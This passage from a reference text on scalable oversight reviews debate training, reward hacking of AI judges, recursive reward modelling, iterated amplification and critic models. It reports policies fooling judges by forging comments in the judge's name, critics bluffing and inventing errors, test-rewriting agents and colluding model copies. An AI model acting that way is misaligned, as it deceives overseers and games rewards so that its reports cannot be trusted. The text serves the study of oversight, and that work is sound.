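In the invented example of reward hacking from the start of this reference, the judge at first accepted 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, which gives an MCC of 0.71. By the end of training, the MCC had fallen to 0.14, even though the mean reward had risen.

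The formula can also be written as

MCC = (t − f) · √(a(1 − a) / (q(1 − q))),

where t and f are the shares of correct and wrong answers that the judge accepts, a is the policy's accuracy and q is the share of all its answers that the judge accepts. The difference t − f is the average extra reward for being correct. It shrinks if Alice tricks the judge into accepting wrong answers, and also if Bob tricks it into rejecting correct ones, so the MCC can reveal hacking by either player.

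A falling MCC doesn't always mean hacking. If the policy in the example became 90% accurate and the judge's initial error rates didn't change, the MCC would drop from 0.71 to 0.56. This effect should be small in the DeepMind experiment, where accuracy changed much less. With the same error rates, a rise in accuracy from 65% to 75% lowers the MCC only from 0.70 to 0.68.

### Peak accuracy

Under RLAIF, the reward kept rising while the judge's MCC steadily declined. The policy's accuracy rose at first, then fell. Under debate, the reward rose less and the MCC stayed stable for much longer. Accuracy levelled off at a slightly higher value after about 40% of the training steps and stayed there.

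| Training | Runs | Peak accuracy on validation problems | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF | 3 | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| Debate | 4 | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| RLVR | 1 | 77.3% | 75.9% |

Kenton and colleagues summarise these figures as the performance gap recovered, the share of the distance from RLAIF to RLVR that debate covers:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%.

The 45% figure is quite uncertain because both differences are small. If the true peak for debate were at the lower end of its interval, debate would have recovered 23% of the gap. If the RLVR peak were at the lower end of its interval instead, the figure would be 66%. The paper acknowledges that the intervals are also too narrow, because they treat several answers to the same question as independent. Picking the best point of each run also slightly favours debate, since a run that stays near its peak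 has more chances of a lucky measurement. Still, the experiment gives good reason to think that debate did somewhat better than RLAIF and worse than RLVR.

### Staying at the peak

Debate's peak accuracy was two points higher than RLAIF's, but it matters more that debate's accuracy didn't fall afterwards. Kenton and colleagues needed the correct answers to find RLAIF's peak of 72.6%. A developer training a model to summarise long documents wouldn't have them. The reward would still be rising when quality began to fall, so the developer would probably train for too long and end up with a worse policy. Training for too long does much less harm with debate, so comparing the peaks understates debate's advantage.

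A developer could limit the damage from reward hacking by paying experts to mark a few hundred answers and stopping training when the policy does worse on them. But this doesn't work if the experts can't tell which answers are right, which is the situation scalable oversight is meant for.

Part of debate's stability might come from slower training. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, to a quarter of its normal value for debate because training two players was otherwise unstable. Also, only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions, so she would probably have taken longer to learn to exploit the judge even if Bob's critiques had been useless. The paper doesn't report an RLAIF run at the lower learning rate, which would have been a useful control.

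Some evidence suggests that slower training isn't the whole explanation. Kenton and colleagues took versions of Alice from different points in training and had them debate slightly earlier and later versions of Bob. Alice's win rate against a fixed Bob rose over roughly the first 40% of the run and then showed no consistent trend. Bob seemed to stop improving even sooner. Accuracy also levelled off about 40% of the way through, so their play had probably stabilised, although they could still have begun to exploit the judge in a longer run.

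### What Alice and Bob wrote

Under RLAIF, Alice learned to add fake comments from the judge or Bob to her solutions. She did this in about 90% of her solutions 30% of the way through training and in almost all of them by 60%. She also skipped steps, used authoritative language and sometimes declared that a problem was flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and often just repeated her reasoning.

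In one problem, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile during the day, and the secretary always types the top one. The task is to count the possible typing orders after lunch, knowing only that letter 8 was typed before lunch. Alice assumed that letter 9 would always come first after lunch and answered 128. The correct answer is 704, because the secretary might have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it could arrive at any point during the afternoon. Alice's solution also included a remark in Bob's name saying he couldn't find any flaws and one in the judge's name saying the logic was clean, and the judge accepted the solution.

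Alice didn't use these tricks late in debate training, although she still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. Bob learned to point out steps she had skipped, which often persuaded the judge. He also quibbled about wording, such as whether the numbers in a problem were real or complex, but this rarely won him a majority of the votes.

One of Bob's better critiques was four sentences long. Alice had to find the smallest value of an expression, and her answer assumed that a certain quantity could reach its lower bound. Bob said that, at that bound, an equation that had to have three positive solutions had only one real solution. The judge worked through this, agreed and rejected her answer. On another problem, Bob objected to a correct solution about a geometric sequence, and the judge checked the algebra and sided with Alice.

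Most runs used a prompt that told Bob to be an "Honest Broker" and to confirm correct solutions. He often did so early in training, but the reward eventually overrode the instruction to be honest. By then he almost never conceded, and he behaved the same way as when the prompt simply told him to argue against Alice.

In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, the gap between rewards on training and validation problems was much larger for RLVR than for RLAIF or debate. With only a fifth of the training data, RLVR's gap grew a lot, and RLAIF's grew only a little. They suggest that rewards from the judge carried over so well to new problems partly because a comment impersonating the judge can be added to a solution to any problem, whereas a mathematical technique helps with only some. If they are right, a small number of problems on which the judge is easy to fool could teach a policy to deceive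 it on all the others.

It isn't clear how much of debate's advantage depends on this trick. A developer who noticed the fake comments might remove them automatically, or instruct the judge to reject any solution that contains them. Alice would then have to find a subtler way to mislead the judge, which might take longer. The experiments don't show whether debate would still do better than RLAIF after such a patch.

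### A weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues then made the judge much weaker by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than 50 words, so it probably couldn't solve the problems itself. The policy exploited this judge faster under RLAIF. Both the judge's MCC and the policy's accuracy held up better under debate, and better still under debate with a rebuttal.

With the rebuttal, the policy's accuracy came close to that of ordinary debate with the normal judge. In preliminary runs, a rebuttal had made no difference with the normal judge, probably because a single critique was enough to keep that judge accurate. Elasky and colleagues also found that rebuttals didn't help, but they hadn't trained their debaters. A trained critic is more likely to bluff, so a rebuttal has more to correct.

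The debates were unimpressive. Against the weakened judge, Bob made up quotations, falsely claimed that Alice had misread the question and wrote in capital letters. His valid criticisms were mostly of Alice's copying errors. Alice used her rebuttals to accuse Bob of misrepresenting her, also with many capitals. Even so, when the judge saw the rebuttal, it focused more on the mathematics, and Alice's first answers were better. Since a developer would keep only those first answers, Kenton and colleagues regard this as tentative evidence for longer debates.

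### Telling the players to mislead

In another test, the prompt told Alice to deceive the judge with a convincing solution whose final answer was wrong. She tried to do this at first, but not always skilfully, and one solution included the remark "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". But training rewarded answers that the judge accepted, and she learned to ignore the prompt and solve the problems. Her peak accuracy was close to its usual level, both with and without Bob.

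Kenton and colleagues also told both players to mislead the weakened judge. Bob kept inventing arithmetic errors throughout training, and the judge often believed him. But Alice's peak accuracy was about the same as in a debate with the normal prompts.

The incentive to win can overcome an instruction to lie, which is encouraging, but ordinary RLAIF overcame it too, so this is little evidence for debate in particular. Debate's advantage was again that the trained model exploited the judge less afterwards. The test was also fairly easy, because Alice still sometimes wrote correct solutions that training could reinforce. A model engaged in exploration hacking might not write any.

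Debate also requires both players to try to win. Kenton and colleagues point out that two copies of an already misaligned model could collude to fool the judge. They hope to avoid this by starting debate training before a model is misaligned enough to collude, but they did not test any model that was already that misaligned.

### Simpler alternatives

Having the judge compare solutions worked less well than adding a critic. Kenton and colleagues showed the judge two solutions to the same problem and rewarded the one it preferred. Because the judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness, the policy learned to exploit the judge faster than with ordinary RLAIF, even though a correct solution might have helped the judge see what was wrong with the other.

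They also required Alice to divide her solution into short numbered steps, which should have been easier to check, but accuracy peaked at a lower level and then fell more quickly. They speculate that the format took up capacity that the model needed for the mathematics. Allowing debates to end in a draw did no better than RLAIF either. These were side experiments, and the comparison of paired solutions was preliminary, so better versions of the same ideas might still work.

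### Can a critic convince the judge of the truth?

Bob's reward stopped improving fairly early in the main experiments. To test whether he could do better, Kenton and colleagues trained Bob alone on solutions from a frozen Alice and used the known answers to set his reward.

In one version, Bob had to say whether a solution was correct and learned to do this reasonably well. In the other, he was rewarded when the judge reached the right verdict, so he had to defend correct solutions and refute wrong ones, and he improved only slowly. The judge's verdicts may have been too noisy for him to learn which arguments worked, or the judge may have tended to stick to its initial assessment.

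This suggests that debate can achieve only so much with this judge, because a policy can learn to recognise a wrong answer without learning to convince the judge that it is wrong. If bluffing is easier than explaining a real error, ordinary debate training will favour bluffing.

### Word limits

The limit on Bob's critiques proved essential. In the preliminary runs without one, he soon won on almost every problem by writing at length, because the judge tended to believe longer text. Kenton and colleagues now think that debate training will usually lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players in some way.

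Bob writes after reading Alice's solution, so he can choose the objection that suits it best, while she has to prepare for every possible objection. This advantage pushes her to write clear and complete solutions, but it also gives him more opportunities to mislead the judge. A word limit reduces the advantage but doesn't make him more honest. Even at 150 words, he used more bold text and emphatic language and occasionally dominated the debate, although Alice's accuracy remained stable.

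The word limit may help explain why these results look better than those of the concurrent experiment with Qwen3-30B, where critics could write several times as much and the judge became less accurate during debate training. The experiments also differ in many other ways, including the models and the difficulty of the problems, so the word limit is only one possible explanation.

The word limit also has drawbacks. Explaining a subtle error may take more than 150 words, and a critic that can't explain it may raise a simpler objection that is wrong. A developer would also have to choose the limit without knowing the correct answers, whereas Kenton and colleagues could use accuracy to check whether their rules were working.

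### From mathematics to other tasks

The main experiments scored only final answers to competition problems, so a policy could reach the right answer through faulty reasoning and still count as correct. This scoring also makes judging harder, because a flaw in the reasoning doesn't prove that the final answer is wrong. The judge may then have to solve the problem itself, which debate was supposed to make unnecessary.

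For tasks such as open-ended research, there may be no single point that settles the dispute, and it is harder to tell a sound argument from a persuasive one. Carro and colleagues found that some weaker model judges became less accurate after reading debates about simple facts, so debate may not keep judges reliable on every kind of task. Kenton and colleagues plan to study less clear-cut tasks, using a stronger model's verdicts instead of an answer key. That would show whether debate protects a weak judge from errors that a better judge can see. But it could miss tricks that fool both, like those that fooled the gold-standard judge in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

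The larger aim is to prevent bad behaviour that comes from rewarding the wrong things. For example, a coding agent might pass its tests by rewriting them, and learn from the reward that it may ignore what the user wanted whenever this is convenient. If a critic exposed the rewritten tests, training would no longer reinforce the behaviour. This seems plausible, but the experiments measured only accuracy and the judge's verdicts, so they don't show whether debate makes a model more trustworthy in general.

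Debate also takes more compute, because each problem needs critiques as well as solutions and the policy takes more training steps to reach its peak performance. If one model plays both roles, learning to criticise may interfere with learning to solve problems. Separate models would avoid this but need twice as much memory.

### Does the gap in ability matter?

Kenton and colleagues write that reward hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the policy. Their test with a weakened judge can't establish that the gap between the two is the cause, because they kept the policy the same, so the judge's quality fell as the gap widened. If hacking depends on the judge's own quality, a developer who upgrades the judge and the policy together should see less of it with each generation, but may not if it depends on the gap.

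In the October preprint *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) tried to separate the two. Wang trained policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on grade-school mathematics, using eight judges in twelve pairings. Wang measured hacking by how far the judge's acceptance of wrong answers rose from its starting level, where 1 means the judge accepted all of them. Late in training, this measure reached about 0.97 with a 1.5B judge and 0.4 with a 7B judge from the same family.

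The judge's initial ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones predicted how bad the hacking became better than its size relative to the policy did. In one comparison, a 3B judge was about six times the size of its policy, and a 7B judge was about five times the size of its own. Yet the 3B judge reached the halfway mark on Wang's measure after about 26 steps, compared with 90 for the 7B judge.

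These results favour the judge's own quality as the explanation, but Wang found that twelve pairings were too few to separate the two statistically. In eleven of them, the judge was at least as large as the policy. In the twelfth, the judge was smaller but solved the problems about as well as the policy, so the study barely covers the case Kenton and colleagues had in mind. Training against the judges also produced no clear gain in accuracy in any pairing, whereas RLAIF in the DeepMind experiment helped at first.

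Wang didn't test debate, and no independent replication of the DeepMind result seems to have appeared by early October 2026. An exact replication would be difficult because the problems and the training algorithm are proprietary. Other researchers could still repeat the comparison with open models and include an RLAIF run at the lower learning rate.

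## What is recursive reward modelling?

Recursive reward modelling rewards a model for giving a person useful help with an evaluation, and the person then uses that help to train a policy on a harder task. Debate training, by contrast, rewards a critic for turning the judge against the policy, even when the criticism is false. Leike, Krueger and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling at DeepMind in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). They wanted to train models to act in the world on tasks whose reward no program can compute, such as developing software or running a business.

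### Level by level

The lowest level is ordinary RLHF. The user who gives the feedback has to be able to judge the model's outputs unaided.

The developer then trains the next policy as follows.

1. The new policy attempts a harder task, whose results the user can't judge alone.
2. The model from the previous level helps the user evaluate each attempt. It might summarise a long output, find relevant facts, solve a sub-problem or interpret the new policy's internal activations.
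3. A new reward model learns to predict the verdicts that the user reaches with this help.
4. Reinforcement learning trains the new policy on those predicted verdicts.

The new policy can then help evaluate the next one. Every model except the last therefore learns to help with an evaluation, which is a different task from the one being evaluated. Leike and colleagues think it might be better in practice to train all the levels together, possibly as copies of one model, so that each assistant learns from the kind of output it will assess.

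The main example is a model that writes fantasy novels. To reward it directly, the user would have to read every novel in full. AI assistants could instead summarise the plot and character development, check the spelling and grammar, and assess how well the prose flows. Each of these tasks is easier than writing a novel because it covers one aspect and requires writing much less text.

But to reward the assistant that summarises plots, the user also has to know whether its summaries are accurate. Another level of assistance would help with this. In a hypothetical example, the novel has 90,000 words in 30 chapters. The user first trains a model to summarise a single chapter in 150 words, and checks each summary against the chapter's 3,000 words. A second model learns to turn the 30 chapter summaries into a plot outline, which the user checks against the 4,500 words of summaries. At 250 words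 a minute, reading a chapter takes 12 minutes and reading all the summaries takes 18, compared with six hours for the whole novel.

In the Future of Life Institute interview *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019), Leike explained how he would plan such a hierarchy. His example was a model that designs computer chips. Even an expert couldn't understand the whole design, but they could say what matters about it, such as its speed and how hot it gets. Each criterion becomes a task for an assistant, such as writing a report on the chip's thermal properties. If that report is also too hard to judge, the expert lists the criteria for a good report and splits the task again. Training starts at the bottom, with the tasks that people can judge directly.

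### What has to be true

The method depends on evaluating a result being easier than producing it. For example, Leike can tell from a video whether a simulated figure has done a backflip, although he can't do one himself. Leike and colleagues accept that this fails for yes-or-no questions, where checking the answer can take as much work as finding it. They suggest asking for an explanation too, because people can usually check an explanation more easily than they can write one. This helps only if people can spot a bad explanation, and obfuscated arguments prevent them from doing so.

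People must also be able to split the evaluation into parts without leaving anything out. If no assistant checks whether a novel copies an existing book, a model could easily earn a high reward by copying a good one. Leike and colleagues suggest that one model could propose a list of criteria and another could point out what is missing. In the interview, Leike said he expected human experts to write these lists at first. He also thought three to five levels might be enough for many tasks.

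The third assumption is that errors don't grow from level to level. If they stay small, Leike and colleagues argue, one could use an argument like mathematical induction to show that the whole hierarchy is aligned. The user can judge the first model directly, and each reliable model makes it possible to train the next one reliably. They call it an open question whether errors will stay small enough.

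### How errors might compound

Suppose a hierarchy has four levels, each level judges correctly 95% of the time, and their errors are independent. The chance that no level makes an error is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. With ten levels, it would be about 60%.

A hierarchy with several assistants per evaluation contains more judgements that could be wrong. If each judgement above the bottom level relies on three others, four levels contain 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 judgements. If each is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, the chance that all 40 are right is 13%. The final verdict is more likely to be correct than that, because many errors won't affect it. For example, a misspelt name in a chapter summary is unlikely to change the verdict on the novel.

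Real errors probably wouldn't be independent, especially if all the assistants are copies of one model. If all four levels failed on the same 5% of cases, there would be no error 95% of the time, compared with 81% if errors were independent. But in the other 5%, every level would agree on the wrong verdict, so none could correct another.

If each level makes a new error 5% of the time but also corrects four fifths of the errors it receives from below, the error rate after four levels is about 6%, compared with 19% without correction. Adding more levels hardly raises it. Leike and colleagues hope for this kind of correction, and suggest using groups of models or training models to look for mistakes.

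The most serious difficulty is that training moves the policy towards outputs that the judge overrates, as it does with a single AI judge, so the 95% may not last. Leike described an example from the Atari game Hero, in which players score points by shooting spiders. The policy stood close to a spider, began to shoot and turned away so that the shot missed, but the reward model kept rewarding it for the expected hit.

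Researchers could fix this by having a person watch the policy during training and give new feedback. In a hierarchy, however, the user sees a complex output largely through the assistants, so if the assistants miss the trick, the new feedback will repeat their mistake.

### Iterated amplification

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) had described a closely related method, iterated amplification, a month earlier. A person splits a hard question into subquestions, copies of the current model answer them, and the person combines the answers. The model then learns to predict the combined answer without the intermediate steps. This makes it a better assistant, so the person can use it to answer slightly harder questions in the next round.

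One of their examples is choosing between two designs for a public transport system. The person might ask which design is more useful, which costs more and what could go wrong with each. The question about cost splits into questions about construction, maintenance and disruption to the city. Combining the answers involves value judgements, such as how to weigh present costs against future ones. The model is supposed to learn these values by predicting the person's conclusions.

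Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five algorithmic tasks. In one, the model received a rule that sends each of 64 items to another, and had to find where an item ends up after up to 63 applications. The procedure splits a question about 13 applications into questions about six, then six more from that result, and finally one more. The model first learned two and three applications, which need no help, and then progressed to larger numbers.

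The models learned all five tasks almost as quickly as models trained on the correct answers, though they used about twice the computation per question. Ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question. In the task with 64 items, errors compounded and accuracy fell slightly at each level, because a harder question needs several correct answers from the level below.

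In these experiments, a hand-written algorithm replaced the person. The results show that a model can learn from its own assisted answers without the errors growing out of control, at least when every question splits cleanly. Christiano and colleagues point out that the experiments don't show whether people can split real tasks this way.

### Three kinds of help

| | Who produces the help | What the policy learns | What the person does |
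|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive reward modelling | Models trained to assist with parts of the evaluation | To produce results that the assisted person approves of | Judges the help at each level, then the results |
| Iterated amplification | Copies of the current policy, which answer subquestions | To predict the answer that the person and the copies reach together | Chooses the subquestions and combines the answers |
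| Debate | An opponent, often the same model | To win the argument | Judges the exchange |

Iterated amplification, at least as Christiano and colleagues tested it, teaches a model to imitate what a person with assistants would say. Recursive reward modelling lets the policy use any method that earns a good verdict. The policy could therefore find solutions that no person would have thought of, as DeepMind's AlphaGo did with a winning move against the Go champion Lee Sedol. It could also find ways to deceive the person judging it. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) treats this freedom as both an advantage and a danger. The two methods can overlap, because Christiano and colleagues expected many applications of amplification to also learn a reward from the assisted person.

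Debate gives the helper a stake in the outcome. In iterated amplification, an independent copy answers each subquestion, whereas a debater answers in a way that supports its own side. Recursive reward modelling can come close to debate, depending on what the assistant does. Leike gave an example in a comment on Vika's *New safety research agenda* (2018), the LessWrong post that announced the proposal. One model proposes a plan x, another names its largest weakness y, and a person decides whether the weakness is real and whether the plan is still acceptable. The first model succeeds if

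∃x ∀y φ(x, y),

meaning that some plan passes the person's test φ whatever weakness the assistant names. Each further level adds another quantifier, as each further statement does in a debate. Christiano called the analogy loose, because real models won't find the best plan or the worst weakness.

### What was new?

In the same comments, Wei Dai asked whether the proposal was just part of Christiano's research programme, since Christiano had already written about applying reward modelling recursively. Leike replied that he wasn't entirely sure. While developing recursive reward modelling, his team had thought of amplification as imitating an expert's reasoning, which seemed quite different. He found Christiano's framework so broad that it wasn't obvious what would fall outside it.

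Christiano described the framework as alternating between two steps. Amplification makes a model more capable, usually by letting several copies work together, and distillation trains a new model to do the same work efficiently. He said recursive reward modelling fitted this description but that, as he understood it, Leike's team had reached the idea "mostly independently". He thought debate didn't fit, although he and Irving believed the two approaches would probably either both work or both fail.

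Wei Dai was right that the recursion was older than Leike and colleagues' paper. In slides from January 2017, Christiano proposed that an expert train a weak agent, work with it to make better decisions, and repeat the process. Leike and colleagues say that their paper builds on earlier work. Its main contribution is a detailed plan for learning rewards at each level and an account of what might go wrong.

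### Objections

Assistants might pursue aims of their own. *An overview of 11 proposals* warns that models in the hierarchy could compete for control of the final result if they care about it and have different goals. Copies of one model might instead cooperate against the user. The overview suggests having the assisted person also estimate how likely each model is to deceive people or cause a catastrophe, and training the model to lower that estimate. But the person would make this estimate with help from the same assistants, so this wouldn't remove a blind spot the assistants share.

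Leike and colleagues propose letting users give feedback on how a model reached its result as well as on the result. They admit this may be difficult if people can't interpret the model's internal workings. Using different models as assistants might also help, but the three model families in Zhou's panel still made many of the same errors.

*ALBA*, a forum post about an earlier proposal by Christiano, raises a more basic objection to the induction. It argues that an agent can't meaningfully be called aligned without considering its capabilities. A reward that matches human happiness in ordinary circumstances may not match it in circumstances people have never imagined, and a more capable agent might bring those about. If so, showing that a weak model is aligned is little evidence that a stronger model trained with its help is aligned.

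Wei Dai raised a similar worry about the user, whose judgement may be reliable only in familiar situations. Leike agreed that this was important but considered it outside the scope of the proposal, which concerned aligning one agent with one user. Wei Dai replied that it's hard even to define that problem without saying how the user's judgement can fail. That reply seems right, because every reward in the hierarchy ultimately depends on human judgements.

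Some tasks may also not split well. In a detective novel, chapter 3 might mention that a character was abroad on the night of the murder, and chapter 29 might reveal that the same character was the murderer. Both chapter summaries could reasonably leave out the date, and then the contradiction would not appear in the plot outline. A separate assistant could check the timeline, but only if someone thought to request that check.

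Christiano and colleagues reply that splitting up the work doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies working together do even slightly better than one, the model can learn from them, and human organisations often outperform individuals despite internal politics and conflicting interests. This is a good answer to the worry that progress will stop, but it doesn't help with a fault that no part of the evaluation covers.

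Leike said the method probably wouldn't work well for moral philosophy. He could judge whether a book on the subject was original, interesting and intuitively plausible. But he didn't know how anyone could judge whether it had changed their values in the right direction, so there would be no reliable judgment to base a reward on.

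## How much of recursive reward modelling has been tested?

Three parts of recursive reward modelling can be tested separately: whether AI help makes an evaluator more accurate, whether training on the evaluator's AI-assisted judgements produces a better policy, and whether that policy can then help people evaluate something harder. Several well-known experiments test only the first. At least one public experiment, a 2021 OpenAI project on summarising novels, tested all three, but training on the higher levels of the task did not improve its summaries.

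### Helping an evaluator

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman et al., 2022) tested the simplest kind of help, a conversation. People answered hard questions after chatting with a language model. The questions came from QuALITY and from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on many subjects. People using the model did better than either people or the model alone, though Recchia and colleagues suggest this may be largely because the people trusted the model.

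Bowman and colleagues described a programme in which researchers run a sandwiching experiment, improve the oversight method and run the experiment again. Their own experiment tried one basic method, and they called the result a proof of concept. They did not train a model on people's answers.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a model specifically to help evaluators. The model learned to write and criticise summaries of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, by imitating human examples. In one example, a summary places a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique is that the summary should mention that the setting is a video game.

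Saunders and colleagues tested whether model-written critiques help people find faults in summaries. Labellers listed every fault they could find in a summary, either alone or with eight critiques to draw on. Some summaries contained a fault that their author had planted. Labellers found the planted faults 45% of the time with help and 27% without it, with a standard error of about five points on each figure. The share of their criticisms that the summary's author considered valid hardly changed (71% with help, 73% without), so they weren't simply agreeing with more complaints.

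The critiques also helped labellers find faults in the model's own summaries. Labellers found something to criticise in 54% of these when they worked alone and in 78% with the critiques, and the average rating they gave fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. A model can therefore help people see faults in its own work, at least when its training hasn't rewarded it for hiding them.

### Flaws that a model can detect but not explain

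A helper is of little use if it can tell that an answer is flawed but can't say why. Saunders and colleagues measured the gap between detecting flaws and explaining them by sampling two answers from a model and choosing between them in two ways.

- The model estimates how likely each answer is to contain a flaw, and the procedure keeps the answer with the lower estimate.
- The model writes a critique of each answer, a person judges whether the critique is valid and how serious the flaw is, and the procedure keeps the answer with the less serious flaw.

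If the model's bare estimates lead to better choices than its critiques do, it can detect some flaws that it doesn't explain. This was the case for the summaries and for a logic puzzle in which the model has to satisfy a list of conditions. For six-digit addition and a reading comprehension test, the critiques led to better choices. On the summaries, the gap between estimates and critiques was about the same for stronger models as for weaker ones.

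Saunders and colleagues point out that the model's estimates could rely on superficial signs, such as a writing style that often goes with poor summaries, so the gap doesn't have to mean that the model knows exactly what is wrong. Their models were from the GPT-3 era and had learned only by imitation, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current models. The measurement is still useful because it shows how much a critic could improve by pointing out more of the flaws it can already detect.

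### Bugs and false alarms

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT, a critic from OpenAI's GPT-4 family that reviews computer code.

Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and wrote a description of each bug. They then ranked several critiques of each altered program. This was easier than ranking critiques of an unaltered program, because they already knew of at least one bug that a good critique should mention. The critic was then trained on these rankings with RLHF.

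This process was slightly recursive because earlier critics helped to select difficult training cases for later ones. The researchers asked contractors to check that an existing critic missed each new bug at least once in three attempts. But the contractors ranked the critiques using their own knowledge of the bugs.

For comparison, other contractors with a median of five years' Python experience reviewed the same kind of code, spending about 50 minutes on each program. Contractors who didn't know who had written each critique preferred the model's to the human one more than 80% of the time when the code contained inserted bugs, and 63% when the bugs were ChatGPT's own mistakes.

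CriticGPT also reported more bugs that didn't exist, and more trivial complaints, than people did. A longer list of problems is more likely to include both a real bug and an imaginary one. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance with a search over 28 candidate critiques, which picked the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + λ × number of passages criticised.

A higher λ produces longer critiques that catch more bugs but also raise more false alarms. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique and could edit it wrote more complete reviews than contractors working alone, and reported fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT alone.

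McAleese and colleagues don't know which balance would be best for training, and counting bugs isn't enough to find out. A policy learns from the difference between how often people accept correct programs and how often they accept wrong ones. If a more thorough critic makes people reject both wrong and correct programs 20 percentage points more often, that difference stays the same, so the policy gets no stronger incentive to write correct programs.

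CriticGPT also found problems outside code. The researchers ran it on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated flawless. When it flagged a problem, a second contractor reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the second contractor agreed that the answer had a serious problem. Without critiques, second contractors gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of the "flawless" answers. This comparison probably overstates the benefit, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged.

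### Training on the helped verdicts

The obvious next experiment is to train one policy on labels from people with a critic and another on labels from people without one, and compare the two. McAleese and colleagues say this would be the ideal test but was too expensive. They assume instead that catching more bugs leads to a better policy, but note that it might not, because a critic could remove some human errors and introduce new, consistent ones that a policy could learn to exploit. Saunders and colleagues also left training on assisted evaluations for later work, and Elasky and colleagues' 2026 study of giving a model judge a single critique did not train a policy on the resulting labels either.

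In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) did use a critic's help in training, but they gave it to the policy instead of a judge. The procedure has four steps.

1. The policy writes eight answers to each question.
2. A weaker model criticises each answer, and the policy writes a revised answer after reading the critique.
3. The procedure keeps the critique only if the revised answer is correct and a separate check finds the critique relevant.
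4. The policy goes through its original answer again without the critique. At each token, it learns to make the predictions it would have made with the critique in view.

The steps repeat with new answers from the updated policy. Jin and colleagues tested the method on instruction following and on difficult multiple-choice science questions.

| Task | Policy | Critic | Accuracy before training | Best accuracy during training | Accuracy at the end |
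|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Phi-4, 14B | Phi-4-mini, 3.8B | 61.6% | 68.7% | 68.7% |
| Science questions | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-1.7B | 38.2% | 42.7% | 39.3% |

The gain on instructions is fairly convincing. On the science questions, the gain had mostly disappeared by the end of training. The researchers found the best point in training with the same 121 questions they used to measure accuracy, which favours lucky results. The final gain of one point could easily be chance.

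Step 3 uses an answer key, so even the better result doesn't show that a weak critic can replace one. A developer who can check whether a revised answer is correct could also use RLVR. The paper's main results don't include a training run that rewarded correct answers directly, so it isn't clear how much the critiques added.

In a test without training, Phi-4 produced at least one correct answer in 16 attempts on 77.8% of problems in the instruction task. This rose to 90.8% when it revised each answer after a critique. But it was still 88.0% when Jin and colleagues reused critiques that had turned a right answer into a wrong one, wherever such a critique existed. Much of the benefit may therefore come from having a second try. Having Phi-4 revise its answers without a critique would have tested this.

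### A novel, level by level

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained a policy on judgments that people made with AI help, and did so at more than one level. The OpenAI team included Christiano and Leike, who had proposed iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling three years earlier.

A fixed algorithm cut each book into about 200 passages of roughly 600 tokens. A version of GPT-3 summarised every passage, then groups of 10 to 13 of those summaries, and then groups of up to eight of the results. Most books needed three steps above the original passages to reach a single summary. The same model did every step because each one involves summarising a text.

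For training, people wrote some summaries and compared pairs of the model's summaries, and RLHF trained the policy on these comparisons. Labellers read the original passage at the bottom level, and only the model's summaries from the level below at higher levels. To judge a summary one level above the bottom, a labeller therefore had to read at most about 1,700 tokens instead of the 6,000 to 8,000 in the original passages. Reading and summarising a whole book took a person more than 13 hours, over 50 times as long as one of these smaller tasks.

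Wu and colleagues consider this a form of recursive reward modelling if the lower summaries are meant to help people evaluate the higher ones. The form is limited because the labellers saw only what the policy had seen. If a summary left out an important event, nobody judging the next level could notice. The researchers would have preferred labellers to use the summaries as an aid and consult the book when necessary, but this would have complicated the project, and their models could read only 2,048 tokens at a time.

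"Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback" tested its method on 40 popular books from 2020, which were too recent to be in the model's training data. Two people read each book and rated summaries of it from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6 and more than 15% received a 5, but its average rating was well below that of human-written summaries.

Errors built up from level to level. Summaries of whole books received significantly lower ratings than the model's work on any individual step. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand for a dance. The model saw too little of the chapter to know this and reported a marriage proposal. A labeller at the next level who read only that summary would have had no reason to doubt it.

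Training on the higher levels brought no clear benefit. One version of the policy, trained only on the first group of passages in each book and the summary that combined them, did about as well on whole books as versions trained on every level. The last large model trained on every level was noticeably worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues suggest that the labels became less reliable higher up, because labellers agreed with each other less when the summaries they read were less coherent. The researchers also did little tuning of their largest models and couldn't rule out a bug.

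A policy trained on the lower levels could also do the work at higher ones, which is somewhat encouraging because it would save a lot of human feedback. But every level here was the same kind of task. In Leike's chip design example, learning to write reports on a chip's temperature would not teach a model to design the chip.

The book project therefore shows that people can run the recursion, but not that the later levels are worth running. Christiano and colleagues' algorithmic tasks also had many levels, although a hand-written program replaced the person. Saunders and colleagues in 2022 and McAleese and colleagues in 2024 both described further levels as future work, but an AI company could have trained models on critic-assisted labels since then without publishing a comparison.

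### Critiques of critiques

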